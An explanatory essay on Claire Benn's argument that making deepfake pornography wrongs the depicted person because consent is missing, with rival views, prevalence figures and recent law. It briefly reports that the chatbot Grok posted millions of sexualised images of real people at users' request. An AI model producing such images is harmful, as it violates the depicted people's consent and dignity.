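# Claire Benn on deepfakes, pornography and consent

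## What deepfake pornography is and why its wrong needs explaining

Deepfakes are images or videos altered or generated with artificial intelligence so that a real person appears to do or say something they never did. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with the likenesses of famous women. Pornography was the first use of deepfakes to attract attention and remains the main one, but public debate has since concentrated on fabricated political speeches and the damage they do to trust in evidence. Most people immediately disapprove of a sexual deepfake of someone who never agreed to it. It is harder to say why, especially when the maker shows the image to nobody.

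The philosopher Claire Benn works on ethics and technology at the University of Cambridge. Her PhilPeople profile lists her as an assistant professor who leads a master's course in the ethics of AI. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025), Benn asks what complaint the people depicted in deepfake pornography have against its makers. The paper draws on her 2019 chapter about how digital photography changes the idea of an image, and in particular of a sexual image of a child.

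### The definition, and a quarrel over the word

Pornography is notoriously difficult to define, so instead of defining it, Benn assumes that readers have a working grasp of photographic pornography and defines the deepfake kind by comparison. Deepfake pornography uses photographs or video of an actual person and deepfake technology to produce a false or misleading image that would count as pornography if it were a photograph. The source photographs can be innocent. A drawing done from memory falls outside the definition. Benn avoids the older legal terms "pseudo-photograph", because it can include pictures that a computer generated from scratch, and "morphed", because it fits only one of the many ways to alter an image.

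This definition does not mention consent. If an adult asked for such a video of herself, it would still be deepfake pornography in Benn's sense, and whether making it wronged anyone would be an open question.

The lawyers Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, an expert opinion on reform of the criminal law, object to the word "pornography" because it generally refers to legitimate material made with consent. Using it for a fabricated image of someone who never agreed makes the abuse sound milder than it is, and victims struggle to describe what happened to them in terms of sexual gratification. McGlynn and Toparlak also dislike "fake", since the images feel real to the people in them, and prefer "sexual digital forgery". The computer scientists Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery".

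The objection seems right for a statute or a victims' helpline. In a philosophical argument, however, using a name like "deepfake sexual abuse" would assume the conclusion that Benn is trying to reach by reasoning. Her term is best read as describing what the image looks like and where it came from, without implying that anybody agreed to it.

### How common it is

Benn takes her figures from the cybersecurity company Deeptrace, which found in 2019 that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Qiwei and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that up to 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic. The proportion has barely changed, but the volume has grown. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest deepfake pornography websites held about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 people. In the nine days from 31 December 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on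 the social network X, posted more than 4.4 million images after users began asking it to sexualise photographs of real people.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 to estimate just over three million, including images of men and children. It counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Many such pictures would not be pornography if they were photographs, so an unknown part of the total falls outside Benn's definition.

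A study led by RMIT University in Melbourne asked more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States about AI-generated image-based abuse, which covered making intimate images of someone without consent, sharing them and threatening to release them. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% had experienced at least one of these since turning 18. In an earlier survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% knew of someone generating such images of them. This figure is probably lower partly because it covers only the making of images.

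In the RMIT study, men reported the abuse far more often than women (10.2% against 3.8%), though women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Audits of material publicly available online, however, find mostly women. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found 138 women and nine men either depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. A follow-up by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and counted 46 women and four men. That count includes members linked to deepfake pornography only by leftover search results or by pages that advertise the tools beside a politician's biography. The audit found live manipulated images of eight members, all of them women.

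These findings can all be true, because the survey covers private life and includes threats, while the audits cover politicians and material that a search engine can reach. But the survey is a reason not to assume that an explanation of the wrong only has to fit women.

### What is there to complain of?

People who object to how pornography is made, rather than to its effects on an audience, usually point to what happened in front of the camera. Critics of the adult industry have described the harm it does to performers. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court gave a similar reason for prohibiting sexual images of children, which was that producing them involves abusing a child. On this view, a photograph matters morally because someone had to be wronged to make it.

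A deepfake breaks that link. No one filmed the depicted person, touched her or spied on her, and the source photograph may be one she published herself. The act on the screen never happened to her. If the usual complaint about production is that someone was abused during it, she seems to have no complaint about production. Yet she plainly appears to have one, and it appears to be hers in particular. Benn calls this the puzzle of deepfake pornography.

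Benn first reviews the objections that philosophers and lawyers have already made to such images. She sets aside cases where someone uses a deepfake to commit a further wrong, since that wrong would be the same whatever means they used. She considers only private use for sexual arousal, which leaves three arguments.

The oldest objection to pornography is that it depraves or corrupts the person who looks at it, an idea present in obscenity law since the English case of *Regina v. Hicklin* in 1868. On this account, a deepfake that looks like ordinary pornography should corrupt its viewers in the same way.

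Another argument concerns pornography's effect on its viewers. Feminist critics such as Helen Longino, Catharine MacKinnon and Anne Eaton have argued that violent pornography encourages men to commit violence against women, or at least to tolerate it. This argument applies even if the events on screen never took place, because the harm comes from how audiences receive them.

The remaining argument is that pornography harms women as a group by making inequality between men and women sexually exciting, which helps to keep women subordinate. On this view, a woman can suffer from pornography without appearing in it or meeting anyone who watches it. The philosopher Carl Öhman has applied the argument to deepfakes because their consumption is so heavily gendered.

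Benn is sympathetic to much of this and rejects none of it, but she argues that it doesn't solve the puzzle. The arguments concern how the images are used, while the puzzle is about making them. They also depend on causal claims that researchers have found very hard to establish, so a depicted person's grievance would have to wait for the results of studies of viewers' behaviour. Most importantly, they locate the harm in other people: the viewer, the viewer's possible victims, women in general. The three arguments would lose little of their force if the maker had used an invented face, even though there would then be no depicted person whose complaint needed explaining. The last argument does cover a depicted woman, but it gives her only the same complaint as every other woman.

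Deepfakes often harm the people in them. Almost 87% of the victims in the RMIT study reported at least one effect on their lives, such as on their health, relationships, work or finances. McGlynn and Toparlak add that creation alone can feel like an assault and works as an implicit threat, because a digital file is so easy to share. This is evidence of serious harm, and it may be enough for the purposes of law. But the injuries to individuals occur because the person learns of the image or because others see it, so to find out whether making the image is wrong in itself, we have to consider cases where neither happens.

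### Öhman's private deepfake

In 2020, Öhman constructed a case in which a man takes video that a woman has posted publicly and turns it into deepfake pornography for his own use, knowing that she would disapprove. Öhman stipulates that nobody else can ever see the result and that she can never find out. He expects most people to think that the man has still done something wrong.

Öhman then compares the case with sexual fantasy. People commonly imagine others in sexual situations without asking them, and few moralists condemn ordinary fantasies of this kind. Both the fantasy and the deepfake are images that one person has assembled from what he has seen of another. If the deepfake is never discovered or shared, it is hard to find a difference that makes the fantasy acceptable and the deepfake not. This leaves a choice between accepting private deepfakes and condemning ordinary fantasies,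 which Öhman calls the "pervert's dilemma".

Öhman's solution relies on what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls levels of abstraction, meaning how much of an act's setting a description leaves out. Öhman concedes that a deepfake is no worse than a fantasy when the case is described only as something one individual does with an image of another. When the setting is included, the deepfake belongs to a practice in which men make and consume sexual images of women who have not agreed to them, and which is closely connected to the degrading of women as a group. Fantasising is a general human habit that plays no such role, even if some fantasies have objectionable content.

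John Danaher (2020), in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies*, doubts both Öhman's thought experiment and his solution. He points out that no existing deepfake is guaranteed to stay private, and he is less sure that he objects once he imagines the risk of exposure gone. He also thinks that Öhman has restated the familiar feminist critique of all pornography. If so, the critique should apply more widely than Öhman allows, perhaps even to a man who privately sketches women he has met. Öhman excludes that case because such drawing is not a common practice of oppression. Whether deepfakes oppress women also depends largely on people sharing them, which the thought experiment rules out. McGlynn and Toparlak reject the comparison with fantasy on similar practical grounds, since a file, unlike a thought, can be leaked or hacked.

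This is persuasive as advice to legislators, but it does not resolve the case, which is meant to separate the risk from everything else and see whether any objection remains. Danaher's hesitation is a more serious problem, because Öhman offers no evidence about what most people think. In *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) put short scenarios to 7,231 people in the same three countries and report that judgements varied with who the target was, how the target was related to the maker and what the maker did with the content. This is some reason not to rely too heavily on a single shared intuition.

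Even for readers who share the intuition, Öhman's solution oddly implies that the woman in his example has no special standing to object. On his account, the deepfake is wrong because of its place in a pattern that no single video creates, so she could object only as any woman could. A man in her position would have even weaker grounds to object.

Benn's argument depends on the distinction between harming people and wronging them. We harm people when we make them worse off, and wrong them when we violate a claim they have, meaning something they are entitled to demand of others. A new bakery that draws customers away from an older one harms the older bakery's owner but wrongs nobody. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her even if she never suspects it and her life is unaffected.

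Like the landlady, the person in Öhman's example suffers no damage to her reputation, her work or her peace of mind, so on most views of well-being she is no worse off. Some philosophers hold that a life goes worse whenever a strong wish is frustrated, even if the person never knows, and they could still call this a harm. But they would have to explain why this wish counts when so many of our wishes about other people's private conduct do not. The natural explanation is that she had a right to have it respected.

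If the person depicted has a complaint of her own, the maker must have violated a claim she holds. Benn argues that this is a claim against anyone making pornography from her likeness or photograph without her consent, though other writers explain the wrong of private creation differently. To defend this view, Benn has to show that consent to an image is separate from consent to any act, since in a deepfake there was no act to consent to.

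## Consent to sex and consent to a sexual image

Benn rejects the puzzle's assumption that making a sexual photograph wrongs the person in it only if the event it records already wronged her. If an ordinary photograph can wrong someone even when the event it records did not, then the fact that a deepfake records no real event doesn't show that it wrongs nobody.

### The act and the image of the act

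Benn argues that an act can be permissible even when making an image of it is not, and vice versa. Witnesses do nothing wrong by giving evidence at a trial, but in Britain a 1925 law makes it a crime to photograph them in the courtroom. War crimes, police violence and domestic abuse are wrong, but photographing them is often permissible and may help bring the culprits to justice.

These examples show that the act and the image need separate moral assessments, but not that the image's permissibility depends on consent. The courtroom rule has little to do with consent, since a witness could not waive it by agreeing to be photographed, and few people think a war photographer needs the soldiers' permission. Benn's claim about consent is specifically about sex. A sexual act is permissible only if everyone involved agrees to it, and in her view a sexual image is permissible only if the people in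 it agree to its being made. She says little about why sexual images should need consent when most photographs do not.

Benn's main example is the hidden camera. Suppose a couple have sex in a rented flat where the owner has hidden one. Both of them wanted the sex, and there is nothing wrong with it. If they had set up a camera themselves, the recording would have wronged nobody either. The owner's recording wrongs them because they never agreed to it, so agreeing to sex cannot amount to agreeing to an image of it.

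A man who secretly films himself having sex with his partner seems to wrong her by making the recording. He has not spied on her in the usual sense, because she has let him see everything that the camera records. This case is a difficulty for a sceptic who could say that the owner's real offence is spying.

The distinction also applies to sexual images of children. Benn argues that children cannot consent to such images, so anyone who makes one wrongs the child in it. This corrects the common view that these images are wrong because each one records an act of abuse. Benn points out that many countries also prohibit some sexual photographs of children in which nobody is abusing the child. Taking these photographs wrongs the child too, so the wrong cannot lie only in the act recorded. Someone might plausibly answer that taking such a photograph is itself abuse, but the abuse would then consist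 in making the image, which supports Benn's point.

Many legal systems already separate the two kinds of consent by age. Benn notes that most Western countries treat people as children until 16 for sexual activity and until 18 for sexual images.

Consent removes only the complaint that the person depicted in a sexual image would otherwise have against its maker. The image may still be objectionable for other reasons. If pornography harms women as a group, for instance, it may do so even when everyone in it agreed to take part.

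### Which consent is missing

Benn adds that distributing a sexual image requires further consent. A person can therefore agree to or refuse the sexual act, the making of an image, and the showing of that image to others, and agreeing to one does not mean agreeing to the next.

The couple in the rented flat consented to sex but not to being recorded. The owner wrongs them even if he watches the recording alone and then deletes it. If he uploads it, he wrongs them again, because they did not consent to its distribution either.

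In other cases, only consent to distribution is missing, as when two people agree to have sex and to film it, but one of them posts the video after they separate. This is the typical case of what people call "revenge porn", though Benn notes that the motive need not be revenge.

The person depicted in a deepfake did not perform the act on the screen, so there was no act for her to agree to or refuse. She has not agreed to the making of the image or, if the maker shares it, to its distribution. A deepfake that its maker keeps to himself is therefore more like the owner's hidden recording than the leaked one. In both, everything the depicted person complains of has happened before anyone else sees the image.

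Pornographic performers whose footage is used in deepfakes may also have a complaint. McGlynn and Toparlak point out that these performers, like the people depicted, have not consented to this use of their image. They also report that some of the footage comes from producers convicted of sex trafficking offences. In such cases, the performer may have been abused on camera, although she is not the person viewers recognise.

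McGlynn and Toparlak compare deepfakes with hidden filming. In their 2024 opinion, they call the creation of a sexual deepfake the "new voyeurism", a phrase they used again in the title of a 2025 article in the *Journal of Law and Society*. In the opinion, they describe voyeurs as relying first on their own eyes, then on phones and hidden cameras, and now on AI, which doesn't require them to be near the victim. Most legal systems punish voyeurism whether or not the voyeur shares the images, and McGlynn and Toparlak think the law should treat the creation of deepfakes in the same way.

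The comparison with voyeurism is convincing if voyeurism is wrong because someone obtains a sexual image without permission. It is weaker if voyeurism is wrong because someone sees something that was really there, since a deepfake does not capture a woman's body or what she did, as a hidden camera does. McGlynn and Toparlak's point that the images feel real to victims does not support the comparison when the victim never finds out. For privately created deepfakes, the comparison therefore needs something like Benn's account, including a reason to think that a fabricated image is of the depicted person at all.

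### Defamation and privacy

The philosopher Philip Brey suggests that people have reason to object to images in which others can recognise them because such images may defame them or invade their privacy. Benn allows that defamation and invasion of privacy may be the best grounds for some legal restrictions, but she denies that either fully captures the moral wrong.

Defamation, as Brey describes it, requires a lie about a person that damages their public reputation by making them look depraved or ridiculous. A deepfake seems to be a lie about the person in it. Benn tests this account on fabricated images that show a child as a victim of abuse. Such an image does not reflect badly on the child, and anyone who thinks it does is blaming the victim, yet making it clearly wrongs the child.

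One might object to deepfakes because people will ridicule the victims, however unfairly. Benn replies that this objection would disappear if people came to treat victims decently, and she doubts that our objection to deepfakes is so fleeting. She similarly argues that stigma could make a deepfake of a politician having gay sex seriously harmful to him in an intolerant country, but a deepfake can still wrong someone when it shows only the kind of sex that her society accepts. Deepfakes made and kept private raise a further difficulty, because a lie that nobody else sees cannot damage a reputation.

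Privacy is harder to dismiss, since pornography usually shows acts or parts of the body that people keep private. Benn asks us to suppose that the source photograph is innocent and publicly available, so that looking at it doesn't invade anyone's privacy. The deepfake seems to expose the person depicted, but viewers learn nothing about her body or her sex life. Although she may well feel violated, on Benn's view the image only simulates a violation of privacy.

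Australian prosecutors ran into the same problem. Until 2024, the federal offence of sharing sexual material without consent covered only material that a reasonable person would expect to remain private. The Parliament of Australia's *Key Issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on the bill to replace that offence, records the Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions' warning that it would generally not cover a deepfake made from an ordinary picture of a victim's face. People do not expect their faces to be private. The old offence probably would apply if the source was a private sexual image. The new offence drops the privacy requirement and depends on whether the depicted person consented.

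The legal scholar Rebecca Moosavian (2026), in *Saving ‘Souls’?*, takes the opposite view. English law lets people sue for the misuse of private information, and Moosavian argues that this protection already covers false information in writing, so it should logically extend to false pictures. She holds that privacy protects people's dignity, relationships and control over how they present themselves to others. A sexual deepfake can threaten all of these without revealing any facts.

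This disagreement is partly about what "privacy" means. If it means keeping the truth about ourselves from others, Benn is right that a deepfake made from a public photograph doesn't violate it. If it includes control over how we appear sexually, a deepfake can violate it, but then the privacy objection comes very close to Benn's own claim that nobody may make pornography of us without our consent. The English judgments on intimate images that Moosavian relies on mainly concern publication, so they are less useful for an image that its maker never shows to anyone.

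Benn also argues that privacy itself depends on consent. We lose some privacy whenever we let someone into our intimate lives, and the loss violates our privacy only if we did not agree to it. This is true, but it does not make privacy redundant. Taking someone's bicycle is theft only if she did not agree, yet we still need the idea of property to explain what the thief did. A defender of privacy could likewise say that consent matters because it is consent to an intrusion. The case against privacy therefore rests mainly on the example of the public photograph, which involves no intrusion to consent to.

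In *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them*, an article for The Conversation, Koplin and Bhatia (2026) agree with Benn that deepfakes do not expose anyone's actual body. Some victims nevertheless describe them as real images that let other people see them naked. Koplin and Bhatia attribute the wrong to the psychological harm victims suffer, whereas Benn attributes it to the lack of consent.

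The harm is real, and an explanation based on it lets us take victims' descriptions seriously without treating them as literally true. But, like other explanations based on harm to the depicted person, it does not show why Öhman's undiscovered deepfake would be wrong. Benn's account does, though readers who doubt that the man in that example wronged anyone will not count this in its favour.

### Have users already agreed?

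Most people who post photographs online have accepted terms that give a company rights over those photographs. If consent is all that matters, the company may seem entitled to use them for pornography. This objection would not apply to a stranger who copies a picture, since the user's agreement was with the company. The objection is more troubling when one business both hosts the photographs and runs the tool that alters them, as with X and Grok.

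Benn first responds that clicking "accept" is hardly consent, because few users know what they are agreeing to, and many depend on the service and cannot realistically refuse. This is a good answer for existing terms of service, but it would not cover an easily avoided website that stated in one clear sentence that it might turn users' photographs into pornography.

Benn relies on the claim that sexual consent works differently from other kinds. If a patient is unconscious, a person she has nominated can agree to surgery for her, but nobody can agree on her behalf to sex or to pornography of her. Similarly, parents can authorise an invasive operation on their child but not a sexual image of the child. Benn thinks this lends some support to the idea that people cannot give blanket consent to sexual images of themselves.

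The rule against proxies offers only limited support here, because it concerns who may consent, while a blank cheque raises the question of how specific a person's own consent must be. Someone could accept that only I can agree to pornography of me and still think that I can agree to it in general terms. The principle that people can withdraw consent to sex at any time may be a better comparison. On that model, a user who had accepted the terms could still refuse when the company came to make an image.

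English law is more permissive than Benn on this point. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but a general consent counts if it covers the particular act. Consent buried in small print would probably still be a poor defence, because it has to extend to making an intimate image, and a maker who wrongly believed he had consent must have believed it reasonably, taking into account any steps he took to find out.

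### Adults and children

On Benn's account, deepfake pornography of a child is wrong for the same reason as deepfake pornography of an adult who has not consented, namely that consent is missing. Many people will feel that this overlooks something, since the image of the child seems much worse. It may also seem odd to object that a child did not consent when no child could.

Benn replies that adults can consent, so at least some deepfake pornography of adults does not wrong the person in it, whereas making such an image of a child always wrongs the child. This shows that the wrong is more widespread in the case of children, but not that it is more serious, because the relevant comparison is with an adult who did not consent.

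Benn suggests that we may have special obligations to children because they depend on us and trust us, which would make the same violation more serious when the victim is a child. She compares this to rape, which is wrong because there is no consent, whether the victim is an adult or a child, but still seems worse when the victim is a child. She adds that other arguments may apply more strongly to images of children, including the argument that they encourage viewers to harm others. These replies are reasonable, though Benn does not develop them. They imply that lack of consent explains why both images are wrong, but not how wrong each one is.

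The rule against proxies also matters for sexual images of children. Many things that children cannot consent to, such as being photographed at a birthday party, are acceptable because their parents can decide for them. If someone else could give permission for a sexual image of a child, the child's inability to consent would not guarantee that the image wrongs the child. Benn treats the rule as a feature of sexual consent and does not try to explain it.

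### Making and sharing in the law

Legislators have generally been quicker to prohibit sharing sexual deepfakes than making them. Australia's federal *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* punishes people who transmit sexual material of an adult knowing that the adult does not consent, or without considering whether they do. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the offender also created or altered the material, but the Act does not criminalise creation alone. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also focuses on publishing, or threatening to publish, real or fabricated intimate images. Some places had already criminalised creation. McGlynn and Toparlak list the Australian state of Victoria, the Netherlands and Texas, although the Texan offence covers only videos and requires an intent to deceive, which someone who makes a video only for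 himself may not have.

England and Wales now treat making a deepfake intimate image without consent as a separate offence. On 15 January 2026, weeks after the Grok images began to appear, the victims minister, Alex Davies-Jones, told the chair of the House of Commons Justice Committee that she had signed the regulations to bring the new offences into force on 6 February (Davies-Jones 2026, *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*). Sharing such images was already a crime, as was making an indecent image of a child. The new law also covers asking someone else to create a deepfake, even if nobody does. An earlier government proposal, from April 2024, would have required prosecutors to prove that the maker wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. McGlynn and Toparlak objected that motives are hard to prove and make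 no difference to the victim. The offence that Parliament passed doesn't require proof of motive. It depends on whether the depicted person consented and whether the maker reasonably believed that she did, though the maker can also raise a defence of reasonable excuse.

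## When a fabricated image is of a real person

The English offence and Benn's argument both depend on whether the depicted person consented, so both presuppose that the image depicts someone in particular. A photograph obviously does. Benn argues that a deepfake can too, because an image can be "of" someone through likeness or through physical origin, and a deepfake can preserve both. This answers the possible objection that the figure in a deepfake is invented and merely looks like a real woman, so nobody's permission is needed.

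### Likeness and trace

Likeness matters because it makes a person identifiable, which raises the question of who has to recognise them. American law on sexual images of children refers to someone recognisable as an actual person by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a unique birthmark. Benn finds this narrow and subjective, since few birthmarks are unique and some features identify us only to people who know us well. The law on intimate images of adults has a similar gap. As Mai, Heine and colleagues point out in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), it requires a real, identifiable person, but existing guidance doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be or which features count. Under any definition, though, a deepfake can keep someone identifiable, and almost all deepfake pornography does.

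A less obvious link between an image and a person is the image's physical origin. Benn draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished between two kinds of signs, icons, which resemble what they stand for, and indices, which have a real link to it. A painted portrait is an icon, while a footprint is an index of the foot that made it. A photograph is both, because it usually looks like the person in it and it exists because light from that person reached a camera. Benn calls this physical link a material connection, a term she adapts from the film scholar Mary Ann Doane.

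The critic Susan Sontag illustrated the power of this connection with an imaginary photograph of Shakespeare. She thought we would probably prefer it to a portrait by Holbein, even if it were so faded that we could barely make him out, and that having it would be like having "a nail from the True Cross". The portrait would tell us far more about Shakespeare's appearance, so we must value the photograph for its contact with the man himself.

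This evidence shows what viewers value, but not that the person in a photograph has any claim over its use. To support that claim, Benn asks us to imagine that someone photographs you from the neck down, or takes a picture so blurred that even you could not tell who it was. It would still be a photograph of you. If the hidden camera in the rented flat had missed the couple's faces, they would still have a complaint against the owner. A person can therefore have a claim over a sexual image without being identifiable in it, and on this point Benn's account goes further than the law.

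### Churchill in the sand

Likeness by itself may also not be enough to create a need for consent. In *Brains in a vat*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to form a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. He expects most people to agree, on reflection, that the ant has not made a picture of Churchill. It has never seen him, or even a picture of him, and it did not mean to draw anything. Benn concludes that a likeness may not require consent unless it results from a suitable connection to the person. In deepfake pornography, the source photographs provide that connection.

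She finds a case of identical twins less clear. If one twin appears in pornography, people may mistake her for her sister, who could understandably object. But the camera never recorded the sister, so the twin who appears in the film could answer that it is not of her sister.

Putnam's ant example shows that a picture of someone needs more than likeness, but it doesn't show that the picture must be made from a photograph. The ant has had no contact with Churchill and doesn't intend to portray him. A cartoonist who draws Churchill from memory has both the contact and the intention, and the cartoon is of him even though no photograph was used. This matters when a computer generates an image without a photograph.

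### The photographer and the handprint

Benn's reviewers raised the opposite worry, that physical origin without likeness is too weak a link to create a claim. A photograph owes its existence to the photographer as much as to the person in front of the lens, yet we would not normally call it a photograph of the photographer. Or suppose a couple have sex in an alley and one of them leaves a swirled handprint in wet paint on a fence. If the fence's owner puts the handprint in a pornographic image, does he need that person's consent?

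Benn doubts that any answer will satisfy everyone. She suggests that where a material connection exists, a person's claim grows stronger the more the image resembles them, but remains even when nobody could recognise them. She adds that even the photographer and the person who left the handprint might understandably object to some uses. Someone who photographs tidy playrooms would be horrified if the pictures were used as backgrounds for sexual images of children. The person behind the handprint might be just as horrified if a racist terrorist group adopted it as a symbol. Benn sets aside causes that do not show up in what the camera captures.

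The horror is understandable but proves little, since we can hate what others do with things we have made without having any claim that they stop. Setting aside unseen causes is a better reply to the first example, because there is a principled difference between the sitter, whom the camera recorded, and the photographer, whom it didn't. But it doesn't answer the handprint example, since a handprint is a record of the hand that made it, and Benn herself lists footprints and death masks among such traces. Her sliding scale handles the handprint better, because a handprint looks so little like the person who left it that any claim would be weak.

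### Doctoring a photograph

Benn argues that the history of photography offers no clear point at which alteration destroys a photograph's material connection to its subject. Anyone who thinks that photographs have this connection and deepfakes lack it must identify such a point. From the 1850s, photographers combined several negatives into one picture, partly because an exposure long enough for the subject left the sky too bright. Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and wrinkles and slimmed waists, as manuals of the period recommended. Phones can now apply a filter before the user takes the picture, so no unaltered original exists. Yet adding a filter to a sexual photograph does not remove the need for consent from the person in it.

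Benn concedes that enough alteration can break the connection. If someone used a single pixel from your photograph to set the skin colour of a figure having sex, you would perhaps have no claim over the result. She leaves the question of exactly how much alteration is enough to future research.

A sceptic could object that two extremes can really differ even when the change between them is gradual, as with day and night. A retouched portrait records a person who really sat for it, whereas deepfake pornography shows an event that never took place. Benn can accept this, because her claim is about the image's link to a person, not to an event. In that respect, a face taken from someone's photograph is much closer to the retouched portrait than to the pixel.

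The filter example shows only that altering a photograph cannot remove an existing need for consent. Many source photographs are innocent, and taking them required no sexual consent. Benn therefore also has to explain how altering such a photograph creates a new need for consent.

### How an innocent picture becomes pornography

Her explanation starts from a definition in the philosopher Michael Rea's *What Is Pornography?* (2001). His opening example is a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe. Two American states banned it when it appeared in a calendar in the late 1940s, but *Life* magazine printed it in 1996 without becoming a pornographic magazine. Most people would agree that the same photograph would have been pornography in *Hustler*. Its content is the same in each place, so content alone cannot determine whether a picture is pornography.

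According to Rea, people treat something as pornography, roughly, when they look at it mainly for sexual arousal, and not because they believe it was meant to foster intimacy between them and the person in it. An item is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it this way. It need not contain nudity or sex. Rea imagines an island whose inhabitants find shoes intensely arousing, and argues that their shoe magazines would be pornography.

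Benn adds consent to this account. A picture of a woman in a bikini is not necessarily pornography, but displaying it on a hard-core website gives it an audience that will treat it as pornography. Adding sexual content to the picture has the same effect. Either way, someone has made pornography from her image, and she did not agree to that by posing for the photograph or putting it online. Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar conclusion under privacy law in June 2026. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), the commissioner found that X and xAI had not obtained valid consent to use personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes.

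Rea applies his definition to individual copies of a picture, which suits Benn, because the copy on the website can be pornography while the copy in the family album is not. But he also emphasizes the intended audience, which fits her example less well. He thinks American shoe catalogues would not become pornography if someone shipped them to the island, because their publishers produced them for other readers. Benn's website example therefore works only if posting the bikini picture produces a new copy for a new audience, which is a fair description of what happens online.

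On this account, a man who saves a stranger's holiday picture to a private folder for his own arousal also makes pornography, because he produces a copy for his own use as pornography. If making pornography of someone always requires her consent, he wrongs her by saving the picture without it. Some readers will accept this awkward consequence, while others will think he does nothing wrong until he alters the picture. The case against deepfakes does not depend on which view is right, since deepfakes always involve an alteration.

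Intimate images raise a further problem. Rea's definition of pornography normally excludes sexual photographs that a woman has taken of herself for her husband. By the same test, a sexual deepfake that a man made of his wife to feel closer to her might not count as pornography, but making it without her agreement would still seem to wrong her. Benn's argument is safer if consent is necessary for sexual images in general, as her discussion of hidden cameras already suggests.

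### The argument in premises

Benn's whole argument can now be set out in steps:

1. Making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, separately from any consent to a sexual act.
2. An image can be of someone because they are identifiable in it or because it has a material connection to them.
3. Doctoring a photograph, with AI or by any other method, can leave these connections intact.
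4. Adding sexual content to an innocent photograph, or placing it in a sexual context, can make it pornography.
5. Deepfake pornography that preserves either connection is therefore pornography of a real person, and making it requires that person's consent.
6. Making pornography of someone without the consent it requires wrongs them.

Benn concludes that anyone who makes deepfake pornography of a person who does not or cannot consent wrongs that person, even if the event shown never happened and the image harms nobody.

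The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Benn defends it for photographs and then extends it to deepfakes, arguing that a sexual photograph needs consent because the person in it is identifiable. Someone could reply that it needs consent because it shows an identifiable person's actual body, which a deepfake doesn't show. The headless photograph doesn't answer this objection, because it also records a real body.

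The reply is most damaging when a deepfake uses someone's innocent photograph but leaves her unrecognisable. The image shows nothing of her body, and she has little more than a material connection to it, so many people will feel that her claim is slight. The reply has less force against recognisable deepfakes. People object to these because someone has presented them sexually without their agreement, and this objection does not seem to depend on whose body appears below the face.

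### The performer's claim

404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* points out that a face-swapped video also involves the performer whose face the software has covered, leaving her body exposed. Her position is like that of the person in Benn's headless photograph. Viewers may not recognise her, but a camera recorded her body during sex. If a material connection can create a claim without likeness, she has a strong claim.

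The performer had already agreed to appear in pornography, so nothing innocent has become pornographic in her case and Benn's extension of Rea does not apply to her. Her case requires a further principle, that consent to one sexual image does not cover every image someone might later derive from it. This fits Benn's view that sexual consent cannot be open-ended. It would be odd if every crop or change of colour required new consent, and Benn offers no test for when an altered image becomes a new one. But replacing a performer's face with another woman's would surely create a new image under any sensible test.

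In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, the philosophers Rini and Cohen (2022) call the same composites "frankenporn", a term they take from the journalist Samantha Cole. They describe the figure on the screen as a sum of body parts from different women. Such a figure cannot have a will of its own, and its apparent intentions belong to none of these women. The maker decides what it wants, as an author does for a fictional character. In their view, frankenporn literally reduces women to interchangeable parts, as feminists have long accused pornography of doing. They also stress that users want particular women, including celebrities, former girlfriends and acquaintances, and they call the result virtual domination.

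On Benn's account, a composite video can be of both women even if the figure in it is neither of them, because one image can have connections to several people, and making it can wrong each of them. Rini and Cohen capture a further wrong, that the composite treats the women as spare parts. Lack of consent does not explain this wrong, because two women who appeared without permission in separate doctored images would have the same complaint about consent.

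The performer's claim is harder to assess when many people contribute to one body. MIT Technology Review reports that developers use performers' videos to train systems on how bodies look and move, and that the software no longer necessarily takes bodies directly from those videos, at least not identifiably.

### Images without a source photograph

Benn is not consistent about images that a computer creates without starting from a photograph of the person. When she discusses the ant, she holds that likeness matters only together with a material connection. In a footnote, she leaves open whether an intention to depict someone might be enough without a photograph, adding that wholly synthetic images are rare. Yet in her conclusion she applies her argument to purely synthetic pornography whose maker intends a real person to be identifiable, which requires that such an intention be enough.

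Benn could withdraw the extension. But then two indistinguishable images of the same woman, made for the same purpose, would differ morally if only one was made using a photograph of her. This is hard to believe, and the woman might need a forensic expert to find out whether she had grounds for complaint.

It would be better to use intention as the missing connection between the image and the person. Likeness would then matter when it came from a photograph or from an attempt to portray that person. A chance resemblance would not count, so Putnam's ant is not a counterexample, because it did not intend to portray Churchill. The drawback is that a sexual drawing from memory would also require consent, even if the artist kept it private. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, avoids this result by distinguishing depiction from simulation.

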